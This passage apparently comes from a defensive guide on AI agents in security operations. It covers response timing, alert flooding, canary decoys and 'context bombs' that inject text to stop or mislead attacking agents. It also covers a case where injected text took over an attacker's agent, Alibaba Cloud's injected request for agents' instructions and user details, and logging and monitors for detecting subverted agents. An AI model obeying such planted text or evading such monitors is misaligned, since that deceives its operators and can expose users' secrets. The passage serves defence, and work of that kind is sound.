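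The fixed playbook should take only actions that do little harm if they are mistaken. If it isolates a machine whenever the agent fails to return a report, an attacker could take payroll offline by planting text that makes the model refuse or crash. For critical servers, a short block on one outside connection would be a safer default, since it gives an analyst some time without creating a new way for the attacker to cause an outage.

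## Responding in time to fast, high-volume attacks

A short automatic block gives an analyst time to review a case, but only if the SOC imposes it before the attacker finishes. A SOC can check whether it is fast enough by adding up its delays and comparing the total with the time an attack takes.

### The time budget

Let A be the time between the first act the SOC could detect and the damage it wants to prevent. The SOC responds in time if

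detection + queueing + investigation + approval + enforcement < A

Detection lasts until an alert appears, queueing until an agent or analyst opens it, and investigation until they reach a verdict. Approval is the wait for a person's permission, if the action needs it. Enforcement ends when the attacker loses access, which may be after the SOC sends the command. For example, disabling an account may leave the attacker's open sessions working.

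Suppose the attacker in the mailbox intrusion finds a cloud access key in an old email and starts using it. The table shows three possible responses, with invented times in minutes.

| Stage | Agent acts alone | Analyst on duty approves | Manager approves at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Queueing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Investigation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 0 | 15 | 60 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
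| **Total** | **7** | **22** | **67** |

Approval takes most of the time in the last two columns. Halving the agent's investigation time would save 30 seconds, while halving the analyst's approval time would save seven and a half minutes. Google reports cutting an investigation from 30 minutes to 60 seconds, but a SOC that has already made that cut would have to find its next large saving in another step, such as approval.

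These delays also vary from case to case. If a SOC's median response takes as long as the median attack, the SOC will respond too late roughly half the time. It is safer to compare the SOC's slowest responses, such as those on a holiday weekend, with the fastest attacks on record.

### How long attacks take

According to Microsoft and the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions took under three hours. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* cites Google on an attacker who took about four hours to get from one stolen account to deep access to the victim's systems, and once took only 15 minutes. Tracebit, which sells decoys that detect intruders, also runs attacking agents in test cloud accounts. In its *Context bombs: Canaries that stop AI attackers*, such agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average.

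Whole intrusions take longer. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes a case investigated by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group. The attacker's agents used more than 50 mostly familiar techniques and did in under 10 hours what would normally take people about two weeks. Forkast reports that the security company Sygnia found a lone attacker who fit several weeks of work on a cloud intrusion into about 72 hours.

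Attackers can move fast without AI agents. Airbus Protect (2026) describes an intruder who used conventional tools to begin mapping a network within seconds of signing in and to steal privileged credentials an hour later. The three-hour ARTEX figure may look slower only because it includes the time spent getting in. The 22-second handoff between criminal groups isn't a usable value of A either, because in many cases the first group delivers the second group's malware automatically, according to Fixed Intel.

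The next table compares the three invented responses with these attack times.

| Attack | Time taken | Agent alone (7 min) | Analyst (22 min) | Night manager (67 min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracebit's test agents, average | 14 minutes | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Google's fastest ARTEX case | 15 minutes | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Airbus Protect's credential theft | 1 hour | In time | In time | Too late |
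| ARTEX cases from Microsoft and the FBI | Under 3 hours | Probably in time | Probably in time | Probably in time |

Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that these frameworks can move too fast for human operators to identify, assess and disrupt an attack. That is plausible for the 15-minute case, but three hours is enough for a person who sees the right alert promptly. Seeing that alert may be harder than responding to it. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) relays a warning from Amazon executives that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

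There are fewer measurements of response times than of attack times. PocketAgents took 26 to 76 seconds to investigate and block, not counting detection. Mitiga's *Under 3 Minutes* gives a vendor's target, not a measured time, for the whole response, including triage. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment was typically fast enough to stop a 15-minute attack and human review was not, but the human reviewers contained almost twice as many attacks. A SOC therefore needs an agent that quickly imposes narrow, reversible blocks and people who review the alerts it did not act on.

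### Authorising containment in advance

The approval stage is slow partly because people have to settle questions during the attack that they could have settled beforehand, such as who owns the affected system, what depends on it and who may disconnect it. CISA advises organisations to identify system owners and designate authorised users who can perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) also reports that the agency urges advance authorisation.

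CISA's advice concerns people, so it is not an endorsement of agents that act alone. But a SOC can use the same preparation for both, because ordinary code can enforce a written authorisation. The stolen cloud key might have one like this:

| Question | Answer agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The cloud provider's own log shows the key creating an administrator account without a matching change record |
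| What may happen? | Disable the key, end its sessions and disable the new account |
| Who may do it? | The agent, or the analyst on duty if the key belongs to a critical system |
| What is the limit? | Three keys a day, after which an analyst decides |
| How does the SOC undo it? | The owning team gets a new key |
| When did someone last test it? | A date within the past three months |

Testing matters because disabling a key might also stop the nightly backup, and a team that first learns this during an attack might re-enable the key in a panic. CISA also recommends rehearsing responses to stolen identities and exposed credentials, and practising quick evidence preservation. A very fast response can otherwise destroy the logs or memory that investigators need.

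An authorisation should expire unless someone renews it, because systems change and an old rule may no longer be right. As with any automatic containment, the trigger should depend on records the attacker can't write to.

A SOC can also increase A. CISA's alert recommends segmenting networks and giving each account only the permissions it needs, which adds steps between a stolen password and anything valuable. Other controls block a step entirely. In the ten-hour intrusion, the attackers tried to plant backdoors in files that configure the victim's cloud systems, but Unit 42 reports that branch protection stopped them. Branch protection is a fixed rule that blocks changes to a project's main code unless set conditions are met, such as a review. It works without an alert, investigation or approval, and doesn't rely on a model that an attacker could deceive.

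### Overload as an attack

Queueing is the stage an attacker can most easily lengthen. Suppose a SOC receives 4,500 alerts a day, or about 3.1 a minute, and has four agents that can each clear one alert a minute, so they keep up. If an attacker triggers ten more alerts a minute, the queue grows by about nine a minute. After an hour, nearly 550 alerts are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two hours. The attacker can then start the real intrusion, knowing that the agents won't examine it for a while.

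Attacking agents can overload a SOC as a side effect of an attack. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* reports more than 270 commands in an hour, and Tracebit relays a case from Google in which an agent generated 240 log entries while trying to get from a database to the underlying server. In another case, an agent used a company's notification system to email more than 1,300 employees. If they all reported the message as phishing, investigating the reports at a minute each would take almost 22 hours of a defensive agent's time.

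According to published figures, one call to the triage models discussed earlier takes 0.9 to 6.1 seconds and costs $0.0008 to $0.009. A million alerts would therefore cost $800 to $9,000, which many organisations could afford once, but handling them one at a time would take about 10 to 71 days. AIDA, which investigates more thoroughly, takes 12.7 seconds and costs 11 cents per alert, so the same million alerts would take 147 days and cost about $110,000. The attacker may spend almost nothing to generate them, since anyone can attempt a sign-in and fail.

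An attacker can also make each alert slower to process. *OverThink* (2025) planted puzzles in public content read by reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models wrote far more reasoning text but still answered correctly. Safety filters missed the puzzles because they were harmless. A SOC that measured only accuracy would miss this attack too, so it should also record and limit the time and text each investigation uses, and keep open any alert that reaches a limit.

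The table shows four ways to handle the million alerts.

| Method | Effect | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1,000 calls in parallel | Finishes in 15 minutes to 1.7 hours at the same cost | Nothing in accuracy, but the provider may not allow it |
| Group the alerts into 1,000 cases | Costs $0.80 to $9 and takes 15 minutes to 1.7 hours, one at a time | One wrong verdict can hide a whole group |
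| Limit how many alerts per source the model reads | Caps the time and cost | A real alert may wait behind the limit |
| Use rules without a model | Takes little time and costs almost nothing | Context, so more false alarms or missed attacks |

Parallel processing reduces the agents' backlog of alerts but moves part of it to human analysts. If the models send just 1% of a million alerts to analysts, and each alert takes ten minutes to review, the analysts have 1,667 hours of work.

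Grouping helps with both, provided the attacker can't choose what goes into a group. If the software groups alerts by account, a successful sign-in could disappear among thousands of failed ones. The software should separate alerts with different outcomes, and group by fields that the company's own systems record. The model should also see more than one example from each group, because the attacker could fill most of the group with harmless alerts.

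A per-source limit on alerts works against one noisy machine but less well against an attacker with thousands of addresses. It could also help an attacker who uses up a stolen account's allowance before doing anything serious with it. The SOC should therefore queue alerts over the limit instead of closing them, and treat reaching the limit as an alert itself. CISA's advice to watch for high-volume bursts of activity applies here because a simple counter can detect them.

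Rules that don't use a model are the most dependable fallback because they keep working when the provider is down or the budget has run out. A SOC can also use them to reserve capacity. If one of the four agents handled only alerts about critical servers, a flood of failed sign-ins elsewhere wouldn't delay those alerts. To delay them, the attacker would have to generate convincing alerts about the critical servers, which usually requires more access.

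### Whether attackers always have the advantage

The usual argument that AI inevitably favours attackers is that they need only one working exploit, while defenders have to stop every one. Attackers can also fail and try again, whereas defenders take a long time to install fixes and must keep services running while they do.

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested this argument in October 2025 with a competition between agents. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to compete. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack its opponent's. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The defending agent had full administrator access, while the attacking agent started with only the opponent's network address.

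| Outcome | Teams, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed one and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender also had no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence looks almost twice as successful as attack if defenders only have to fix one vulnerability (p = 0.019). That lead disappears if they also have to keep services running, and attackers are ahead under the strictest standard. Neither of the last two differences is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the sides were equal. For the strictest standard, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point advantage for defenders to a 29.7-point advantage for attackers.

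The defenders' success rate of 15.2% is low mainly because they often failed to fix vulnerabilities or keep services running. A successful defence required both, as well as no intrusion, so a machine that neither side touched would count as a failure. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines. Of the 25 defenders that fixed a vulnerability, 14 failed to keep their services fully available, and Balassone and colleagues found that the agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw.

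The competition is evidence against the claim that attackers always win, at least when both sides have the same model and the same 15 minutes. It removed the delay in installing fixes, which is one of the main reasons to expect attackers to win in practice. People also had to redirect the agents at times, and the attacking agents struggled with a basic tool for controlling a compromised machine. The defenders repaired software and did not triage alerts or contain intruders, so the results provide little evidence of how quickly a SOC would respond.

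Attacking agents have improved since then. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* reported that, across 26 models, gaining higher privileges was rare for early releases but routine for several newer ones. In Tracebit's November tests of ARTEX, agents that started with limited access to a cloud account reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs. No defender tried to stop them, so the results aren't directly comparable to the competition's. When Tracebit filled the same kind of account with decoys and traps, the agents succeeded in only 11 of 59 runs. The usual argument that attackers have the advantage leaves out defenders' control over what attackers find inside their systems.

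### Decoys that expose an attacking agent

A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password or storage folder, that no legitimate user has a reason to touch. Canaries are well suited to detecting attacking agents because these agents explore widely. Tracebit, citing Google, describes a real intrusion in which an agent listed over 110,000 entries in a company's directory of accounts and machines.

Tracebit's November tests used AntiFox, a modified copy of ARTEX, with six models. Every one of the 59 runs with traps touched a canary.

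| Model | Median time to first canary | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

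A canary alerts defenders early and identifies the account that touched the decoy, which shortens both detection and investigation. It also gives a triage agent evidence that remains valid even if an attacker plants an innocent explanation in the logs. That evidence doesn't prove the account is malicious, because an attacker might get an innocent system to touch a decoy, for instance by sending it a link that it opens automatically.

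An early alert may still not leave enough time to respond. Tracebit estimated that its earlier test agents left defenders about eight minutes between the alert and a critical action. In the invented example, the agent acting alone needs three minutes after the alert, but the analyst needs 18 and would be in time only if something slowed the attacker down.

### Misleading the attacker's model

Attacking agents read text from the systems they attack, so defenders can mislead them much as attackers mislead a SOC's agents. *Cybersecurity AI: Hacking the AI Hackers* (2025) took this further by having a server under attack return text that took over the attacking agent. All 14 variants succeeded, ending with control of the machine that ran the agent. Legal questions aside, a SOC should not copy this, because that machine may belong to another victim. SiliconANGLE reports that Google has observed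 suspected activity by a China-linked group running models inside compromised cloud systems.

A less aggressive method is to make the agent stop. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) put a short text inside a decoy password. The text mentioned a subject that the attacker's model or its provider refuses to discuss, much like the forbidden text in some malware. Across 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which the agent gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. With Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 93% to zero. The subject had to be matched to the model, since the leading Western models and the Chinese ones stopped at different subjects.

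By October, Tracebit was using the term "context bomb" for a wider set of traps, and it tested nine of them on seven models. Most of the traps don't depend on the model refusing to continue. One draws the agent into cracking encrypted files in stages, and another offers to recover a password through a service that keeps making it wait. A fake security report lists the account's real weaknesses but labels them as decoys, so that the agent avoids them. The comparison runs already had ordinary canaries, so the experiment measured what the traps added to them. Each run had a two-hour limit, and Tracebit says it normally does ten runs for each combination of trap and model.

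*'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the traps cut attack success by 91% in the best case and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. In the ARTEX tests a month later, the reduction was about 81% across six models.

Tracebit's cost figure partly reflects the drop in successful attacks, because it divides total spending on the model, including failed runs, by the number of objectives reached. If 91% fewer attacks succeeded and each run cost the same as before, the cost per success would still rise 11-fold (1/0.09). The two published figures may not cover exactly the same models, but they clearly overlap and should not be counted as separate benefits. Whether the extra cost deters attackers depends on how much they spent before. An attacker who previously spent $5 on a successful intrusion would now spend $115,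 which is still very little compared with a ransom.

Time matters more to a SOC. With all nine traps, GPT-6 Astra spent nearly nine times as long on each run and completed fewer than half as many objectives. In the ARTEX tests, GLM-5.3's median first objective came about 45 minutes after its median first canary. That would be plenty of time for the analyst in the example, but the roughly 11 minutes between GPT-5.6 Cyber's median first canary and its only success would not be.

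The traps didn't always slow the agents. Astra reached objectives sooner when it found the fake security report, perhaps because the report pointed to real weaknesses and Astra disregarded the labels. The average time to first objective also excludes runs that never reached one, so it can fall even when a trap works. The two-hour limit, on the other hand, can make the traps look more effective than they are, because an agent that was merely slow counts as a failure, whereas a real attacker could let it continue. It is therefore safer to treat context bombs as a way of delaying attacks so that defenders can contain them, rather than as a way of stopping them.

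### How attackers may adapt

None of the attackers in these tests redesigned their software to avoid the traps, but some real attackers will. Tracebit has published its July texts, so an attacker can filter them out of the model's input. Attackers can also switch models, which ARTEX makes easy.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* shows how much the choice of model matters. In September 2026, the July texts failed to stop either the original Qwen3.8-27B or an "abliterated" version, whose weights had been edited so that it refused less often. Since the texts also failed against the original, abliteration wasn't the reason. Attackers who run a model themselves also avoid the separate safety checks that a hosting provider may apply, which the July texts were meant to trigger.

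Tracebit then wrote a different text that gave the agent a false instruction to stop, and this text stopped both versions in initial tests. It too will probably become less effective once attackers filter for it or train their models to ignore it. The file-analysis experiments showed that a SOC has the same problem with filters against injected instructions.

Traps that imitate real work should stay effective longer. An agent can't always tell a real encrypted backup from a fake one without trying to open it, and if it becomes too suspicious of decoys, it may leave real targets alone, as some agents did in Tracebit's October tests after reading the fake report. An adaptive attacker could send several agents to compare findings, or check whether anyone has used a resource recently. Those checks take time and touch more canaries, but the SOC should still change its decoys regularly so that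 attackers can't learn to recognise them.

### When a trap catches the wrong agent

Many companies run their own agents to write software, manage cloud systems or answer staff questions. A trap that stops an attacker's agent could also stop one of these. Tracebit suggests using texts aimed at models the company doesn't use, and putting them where only an agent that searches everything would find them. The first suggestion offers less protection as companies adopt more models, and it does nothing if the attacker uses the same model as the company.

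Defenders who use such text can expose ordinary customers to it, as Alibaba Cloud did in December 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), a developer had been using the company's official command-line tool through an AI agent for about an hour when calls began to fail. Some calls returned a long block of text addressed to the agent, with a request for the user's login name, email and network address, as well as the agent's task, tools and operating instructions.

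Alibaba Cloud said that this was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, that a high rate of requests had triggered it, and that the information would serve only security purposes. But the developer also received the text after a single request, which the company's explanation doesn't account for. Another user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer's agent did not send the information, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has promised to use such countermeasures only when it has conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop returning them as prompts.

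A high rate of requests is weak evidence of an attack because legitimate agents also work quickly. Touching a canary is much stronger evidence, though not conclusive. A trap that wastes an agent's time does limited harm if it catches a legitimate one, but one that asks for the agent's operating instructions could expose a customer's secrets. It could also teach legitimate agents to follow instructions in error messages, which an attacker could then imitate.

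A SOC that uses context bombs should therefore keep them inside decoys, never use them to ask an agent to send or change anything, and keep a list of every trap so that staff can remove any that cause trouble. It should also protect its own defensive agent, which may open the same decoy and read the same text when it investigates a canary that an attacker has triggered. The alert should include the names of the decoy and the account that touched it, but not the text.

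## Detecting a subverted agent and restoring the defence

An agent that an attacker has misled usually still answers quickly and closes alerts, so the SOC's dashboards may look normal. The SOC has to detect the problem some other way, then rebuild a defence it can trust while the original intrusion may still be under way.

### Signs of a misled agent

The best sign that an agent has been subverted is a conflict between its verdict and a record the attacker can't write to. If the triage agent attributes strange sign-ins to a mail migration but the company's change records list no migration, an analyst should investigate at once. The same applies if the agent clears an account that later touches a canary.

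Unusual closure rates reveal broad failures better than targeted ones. Suppose an agent closes 90% of 4,500 alerts a day. If the alerts were independent, the daily count would typically be within about 20 of 4,050, so a day with 4,150 closures would stand out. A change to the agent's prompt might cause a shift that large, but an attacker who needs only three alerts closed would move the count by three, which is well within normal variation.

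Counting each kind of alert separately helps detect a subverted agent. If the agent normally closes half of its 20 weekly mailbox-rule alerts, and the alerts are independent, it would close 19 or more by chance in about one week in 50,000. Real alerts cluster, and a genuine migration could produce 20 harmless ones, so when the count is high the SOC can check the change records for an explanation.

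Random checks of closed alerts have the same weakness as the overall rate. An analyst who re-examines 50 of the 4,050 closures each day has less than a 4% chance of seeing any of the attacker's three. The analyst would do better to use most of those 50 checks on closures that conflict with another detector.

Unexpected tool use is another sign of subversion, though a weaker one, and it is more informative when the agent has a narrow job. The security company Sophos describes a detection rule that caught a programming agent decrypting sensitive browser data, which password thieves also do. Sophos judged the activity almost certainly benign because the agent was using a browsing add-on. The same action would be much harder to explain in a triage agent, which only needs to read logs and manage alerts.

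The SOC should also compare the agent's prompt, tool list and model version with approved copies, and investigate any unauthorised difference. This comparison won't catch a false finding that the agent saved to memory through its normal process, so someone also has to review the evidence behind new memory entries.

### Records the agent cannot change

An analyst who suspects a bad verdict might ask the agent why it closed the alert. A deceived agent will probably repeat the migration story because it accepted it as true. If the attacker's text is still in the agent's context, it can influence the explanation too. Even without an attacker, a model's explanation is newly generated text that may not describe what produced the verdict. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) lists unobservable reasons for decisions among the problems that existing incident-response frameworks don't adequately address.

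The SOC therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent. The software that runs the agent's tools should log the exact text the model received, each tool call and result, every memory entry the agent read or saved, the model version, the verdict and the outcome of the policy check. It should send these records to a store where the agent's account can't alter or delete them, because an attacker who takes over the agent could otherwise remove the evidence.

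A hash chain makes later changes detectable. If eᵢ is the i-th record and H is a cryptographic hash function, the software stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

with each record. Altering the fifth record changes h₅ and every hash after it. An attacker who controls the whole store could recompute the chain, so the software should regularly copy the latest hash to a system with different administrators. The chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. For that, the SOC can compare the agent's records with those of the systems it uses. If the SIEM logged a search that the agent's own record lacks, something bypassed the recording software.

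Records also have to be usable during an attack. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, explains that CISA wants agencies to organise their logging around this. A SOC could test it by timing how long an analyst takes to reconstruct the decision on a closed alert from last month. The analyst should be careful about giving these records to another model, because they include whatever text misled the first one.

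### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

A busy agent produces more records than people can read, so defenders may want a model to monitor them. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told Congress that the companies developing the most capable models rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Federal guidance issued the same month cautions against relying solely on AI for this.

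Written rules are one alternative, but a rule that examines one action at a time can miss an attack made of ordinary steps. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes Project Quarry, which Cisco released as open source in October 2026, as a rule language for detecting attacks that emerge only across a sequence of benign actions. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) gives the example of an agent that ran permitted commands and ended up inside someone else's systems.

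According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* (2026), Quarry is a Python framework that examines an agent's complete session, including its calls to MCP tools. It is inspired by Snort, which matches network traffic against written rules, and YARA, which does the same for files.

The false migration story shows why the sequence matters. Each step below is part of an agent's normal job.

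| Step | Why the SOC permits it |
|---|---|
| The triage agent reads the mailbox rule's name | It has to read alerts |
| The investigator saves a note that the address belongs to a migration | It has to share findings |
| The response agent reads the note | It relies on earlier findings |
| The response agent exempts the address from detection | It maintains the detection rules |

A sequence rule could raise an alert whenever one agent reads an attacker-controlled field about an address and another agent then exempts that address, unless an agent found a matching change record in between. (This example is invented and isn't one of Quarry's rules.) The rule should require a match because an agent might search the change records, find nothing and exempt the address anyway.

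The rule works only if the software can connect the steps. Three agents took part, and the response agent might read the note days later, so a monitor that examined each session separately would miss the attack. The SOC can avoid this by giving each finding an identifier that stays attached to it in messages and memory. Sequence rules also catch only patterns that someone has written down. Goodtech calls Quarry neurosymbolic, a term for systems that combine written rules with learned models. If a rule depends on a model's judgement, an attacker could deceive that model too.

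### What the US agencies' practices cover

The federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), sets out ten voluntary practices ("super intelligence" is again the government's term for AI; NSA is the National Security Agency). It followed a summer in which several companies' models broke out of test environments and into real organisations' systems. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them.

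The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. Uninstructed actions are those that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. A footnote gives prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as examples of instructed actions, which the agencies would not treat as the primary cause of a control incident. A triage agent that closes an alert because of a planted instruction therefore has not caused a control incident. Closing an alert because of a cover story also seems to fall outside the definition, because the agent is still following its operator's instruction to close harmless alerts.

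The NSA (2026) announcement uses a looser description that covers significant actions outside the user's intent at any stage, including deployment. That could include the actions of a deceived agent. Whether a SOC responds shouldn't depend on the definition, since most of the practices are useful either way.

| Practice | Use when an outsider has deceived a defensive agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Applies: limits on access and a fast way to stop the agent work whatever the cause |
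| 2. Organisational readiness | Applies, if the SOC adds deception to its incident criteria and drills |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Applies in part: closing an alert is expected activity, so the SOC must check verdicts too |
| 4. Validating and securing monitors | Applies, especially if a monitor reads the same planted text |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Applies |
| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Applies, but the SOC needs a replacement for triage |
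| 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Applies in part: a well-contained agent can still give wrong verdicts |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Applies if the missed attack reached customers or partners |
| 9–10. Notifying government and sharing information publicly | Follow the rules for ordinary cyber incidents |

As part of the first practice, the agencies advise giving agents clear instructions about their task and its limits, but this does little against a cover story. They also recommend single-use infrastructure, which would discard a poisoned context after each investigation but not clear a shared memory that persists between investigations.

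More relevant guidance may be coming. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers attacks that target AI systems and lists an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to incident response, as future work. Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have updated their response playbooks for AI incidents.

### From first suspicion to restored service

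The recovery procedure below follows the migration example, with invented times and numbers. On Monday at 9:00 the attacker names the mailbox rule, and within minutes the response agent has exempted the attacker's address from detection. On Thursday at 9:00 someone using that address touches a canary. The canary's alert goes straight to an analyst, who finds that the triage agent has been labelling alerts about the same account as migration traffic and closing them, although no change record mentions a migration.

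At 9:10 the analyst disables the accounts of all three agents, because they share a memory, and ends their open sessions. Telling the agents to stop would not be enough, since an attacker might control how they respond. The team also replaces any passwords or keys the agents could read. Meanwhile, other analysts block the attacker's address and reset the three stolen mail accounts.

Acting on suspicion will sometimes stop a healthy agent. Japan AISI warns that if an organisation can't tell how far an AI incident extends, it may suspend far too much, and an attacker could fake signs of subversion to cause this. When the evidence is weak, the SOC can let the agent keep investigating and remove only its power to close alerts and change rules. In this case two independent records contradict the agents, so stopping them completely makes sense.

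The defence now falls back on fixed rules and human analysts. The rules rank the alerts, and no software may close any. An analyst copies the list of exemptions and then removes the attacker's address from it, so that the fallback rules don't miss the attacker too. Six analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can handle 288 of the 4,500 in an eight-hour day, and the rest stay in the queue.

Before anyone repairs the agents, the team copies their memory, prompts, tool descriptions, settings and activity records, and notes the exact model version. If the SOC runs the model itself, it copies the weights as well. Restoring the system first could overwrite the only evidence of how the attacker got in. The copies contain the text the attacker planted, so the team keeps them where no working agent will read them.

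**Restoring trusted models, prompts and memory.** The team uses the records to trace the false note to Monday morning. The model and prompts match their approved copies, so the team suspects the memory. Deleting only the entries that came from the mailbox rule's name might miss entries with no recorded source, so the team restores Sunday's copy and adds back the later notes that a person has checked. It also changes the code so that an exemption needs a matching change record. Otherwise, the restored agents could accept the same false claim the following week.

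**Alerts closed during the suspect period need to be reopened.** The triage agent closed about 12,150 alerts in three days. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take 2,025 hours, so analysts start with alerts involving the attacker's address and the stolen accounts, then those that conflict with another detector's results. A different agent can help with the rest. At AIDA's published cost of 11 cents per alert, even checking all 12,150 would cost about $1,340. But the second agent might make the same mistakes, so analysts should use its verdicts only to decide which alerts to review first.

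Reopening alerts doesn't recover those that the exemption prevented, so the team also has to rerun the detection rules over the stored logs without the exemption. Here they find that the attacker downloaded a payments file on Wednesday and that the download never raised an alert. If the team couldn't date the start of the deception, it would have to go back to the last time someone had verified the agent's work.

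**Return authority in stages.** The agents come back the following Monday with read-only access.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give verdicts that have no effect | Analysts have compared them with their own, including on replayed attacks |
| 2 | Close low-risk alerts that pass the policy check | No unexplained conflicts with other detectors |
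| 3 | Impose short, reversible blocks | The SOC has tested the limits and the fallback |
| 4 | Propose exemptions for a person to approve | None: approval stays in place |

A week without incidents is not enough to move up a stage, because real attacks are rare and the agents may not have faced one. Someone who understands the remaining risk should make the decision. Johnson reports that the federal guidance calls for company executives to be involved in pausing and restarting AI projects. In a SOC, the equivalent is probably its head, since analysts with a long queue have a strong reason to want the agents back early. According to TinyFish, agencies from five countries likewise advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency in joint guidance from May 2026.

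### Whether an agent can certify the recovery

The attacker may also have left a way back into the company's machines. An agent could check them faster than a person, but no model in *SecRespond* found and fixed everything on any of its ten machines, which is a strong reason not to let an agent declare a machine clean.

For that July 2026 benchmark, researchers attacked each machine over real network connections. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger alerts, and the rest changed files and settings. Each of the 23 models received the alerts, security scan results and a copy of the disk. None could change the machine, so they could only propose repairs in their reports.

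Three models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints. Each checkpoint was worth up to three points for finding and explaining a problem and up to two for a correct and complete repair. The table shows the share of points that five of the tested models earned, overall and for persistence. Persistence means anything an attacker installs to survive a restart or clean-up, such as a scheduled task or an extra account.

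| Model | Detection, overall | Repair plan, overall | Detection of persistence | Repair plan for persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 65.7% | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% | 68.4% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 61.2% | 56.1% | 44.1% |

Opus 4.7 leads partly because its average leaves out one machine that it refused to examine. A SOC would have had no report on that machine. Counting the refusal as zero would lower Opus 4.7's scores to about 71% on detection, behind Opus 4.6, and about 59% on repair, behind Sonnet 4.5.

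The models missed silent changes mainly because they started from the alerts and followed the evidence outwards, rarely examining the whole disk. A new scheduled task that isn't running leaves no suspicious process or network connection for an alert to point to. Once the agent has explained every alert, it may also have a convincing account of the attack and little reason to keep looking. On average, the models earned 75.4% of the detection points for malicious files, processes and network addresses, but only 58.8% for persistence. A conventional scanner did far worse, earning 43.6% and 2.1% respectively.

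Repair plans had a similar weakness. The models often proposed a correct first step, such as stopping a malicious process, but then failed to replace leaked passwords, block the attacker's outbound connection or check that the business service still worked. On one machine, which the attacker entered through the Log4j flaw, GPT-5.5 earned 96.5% of the detection points but 33.3% of the repair points. Newer models usually did better than their predecessors, but Kimi K2.6 wrote worse plans than K2.5.

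These gaps matter more for certification than for ordinary investigation, because one missed backdoor is enough to let the attacker return. Suppose a machine has five backdoors and an agent has an independent 80% chance of finding each. It would find all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

Rebuilding a compromised machine from a copy made before the intrusion is safer than relying on an agent to find everything the attacker changed. The team still has to replace stolen passwords and fix the original weakness, since a clean copy would contain both. Where rebuilding isn't possible, ordinary code can give the agent a fixed list of places to inspect and reject any report that skips one. *SecRespond*'s 21 categories of persistence would be a good start for that list. A person should then check the results with tools that don't rely on the agent, even if the agent finds no backdoor. If it does find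 one, the SOC should delay the machine's return to service.

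## Testing the defence before relying on it

A SOC that tests its agents at each stage of restoring them can do most of the same testing before it gives them any authority. It should first define failure, then measure how the agent handles ordinary attacks and harmless activity. Next, it should test the agent against fixed attack texts, then attackers who adapt, then kinds of attack that nobody used for tuning. The last test should cover the whole defence, including recovery. This order saves money because an agent that fails a cheap early test doesn't need the expensive later ones.

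### Defining failure in advance

Test results should include four measures together, since an agent can look perfect on any one of them and still be useless.

| Measure | How to count it | A useless agent that scores perfectly |
|---|---|---|
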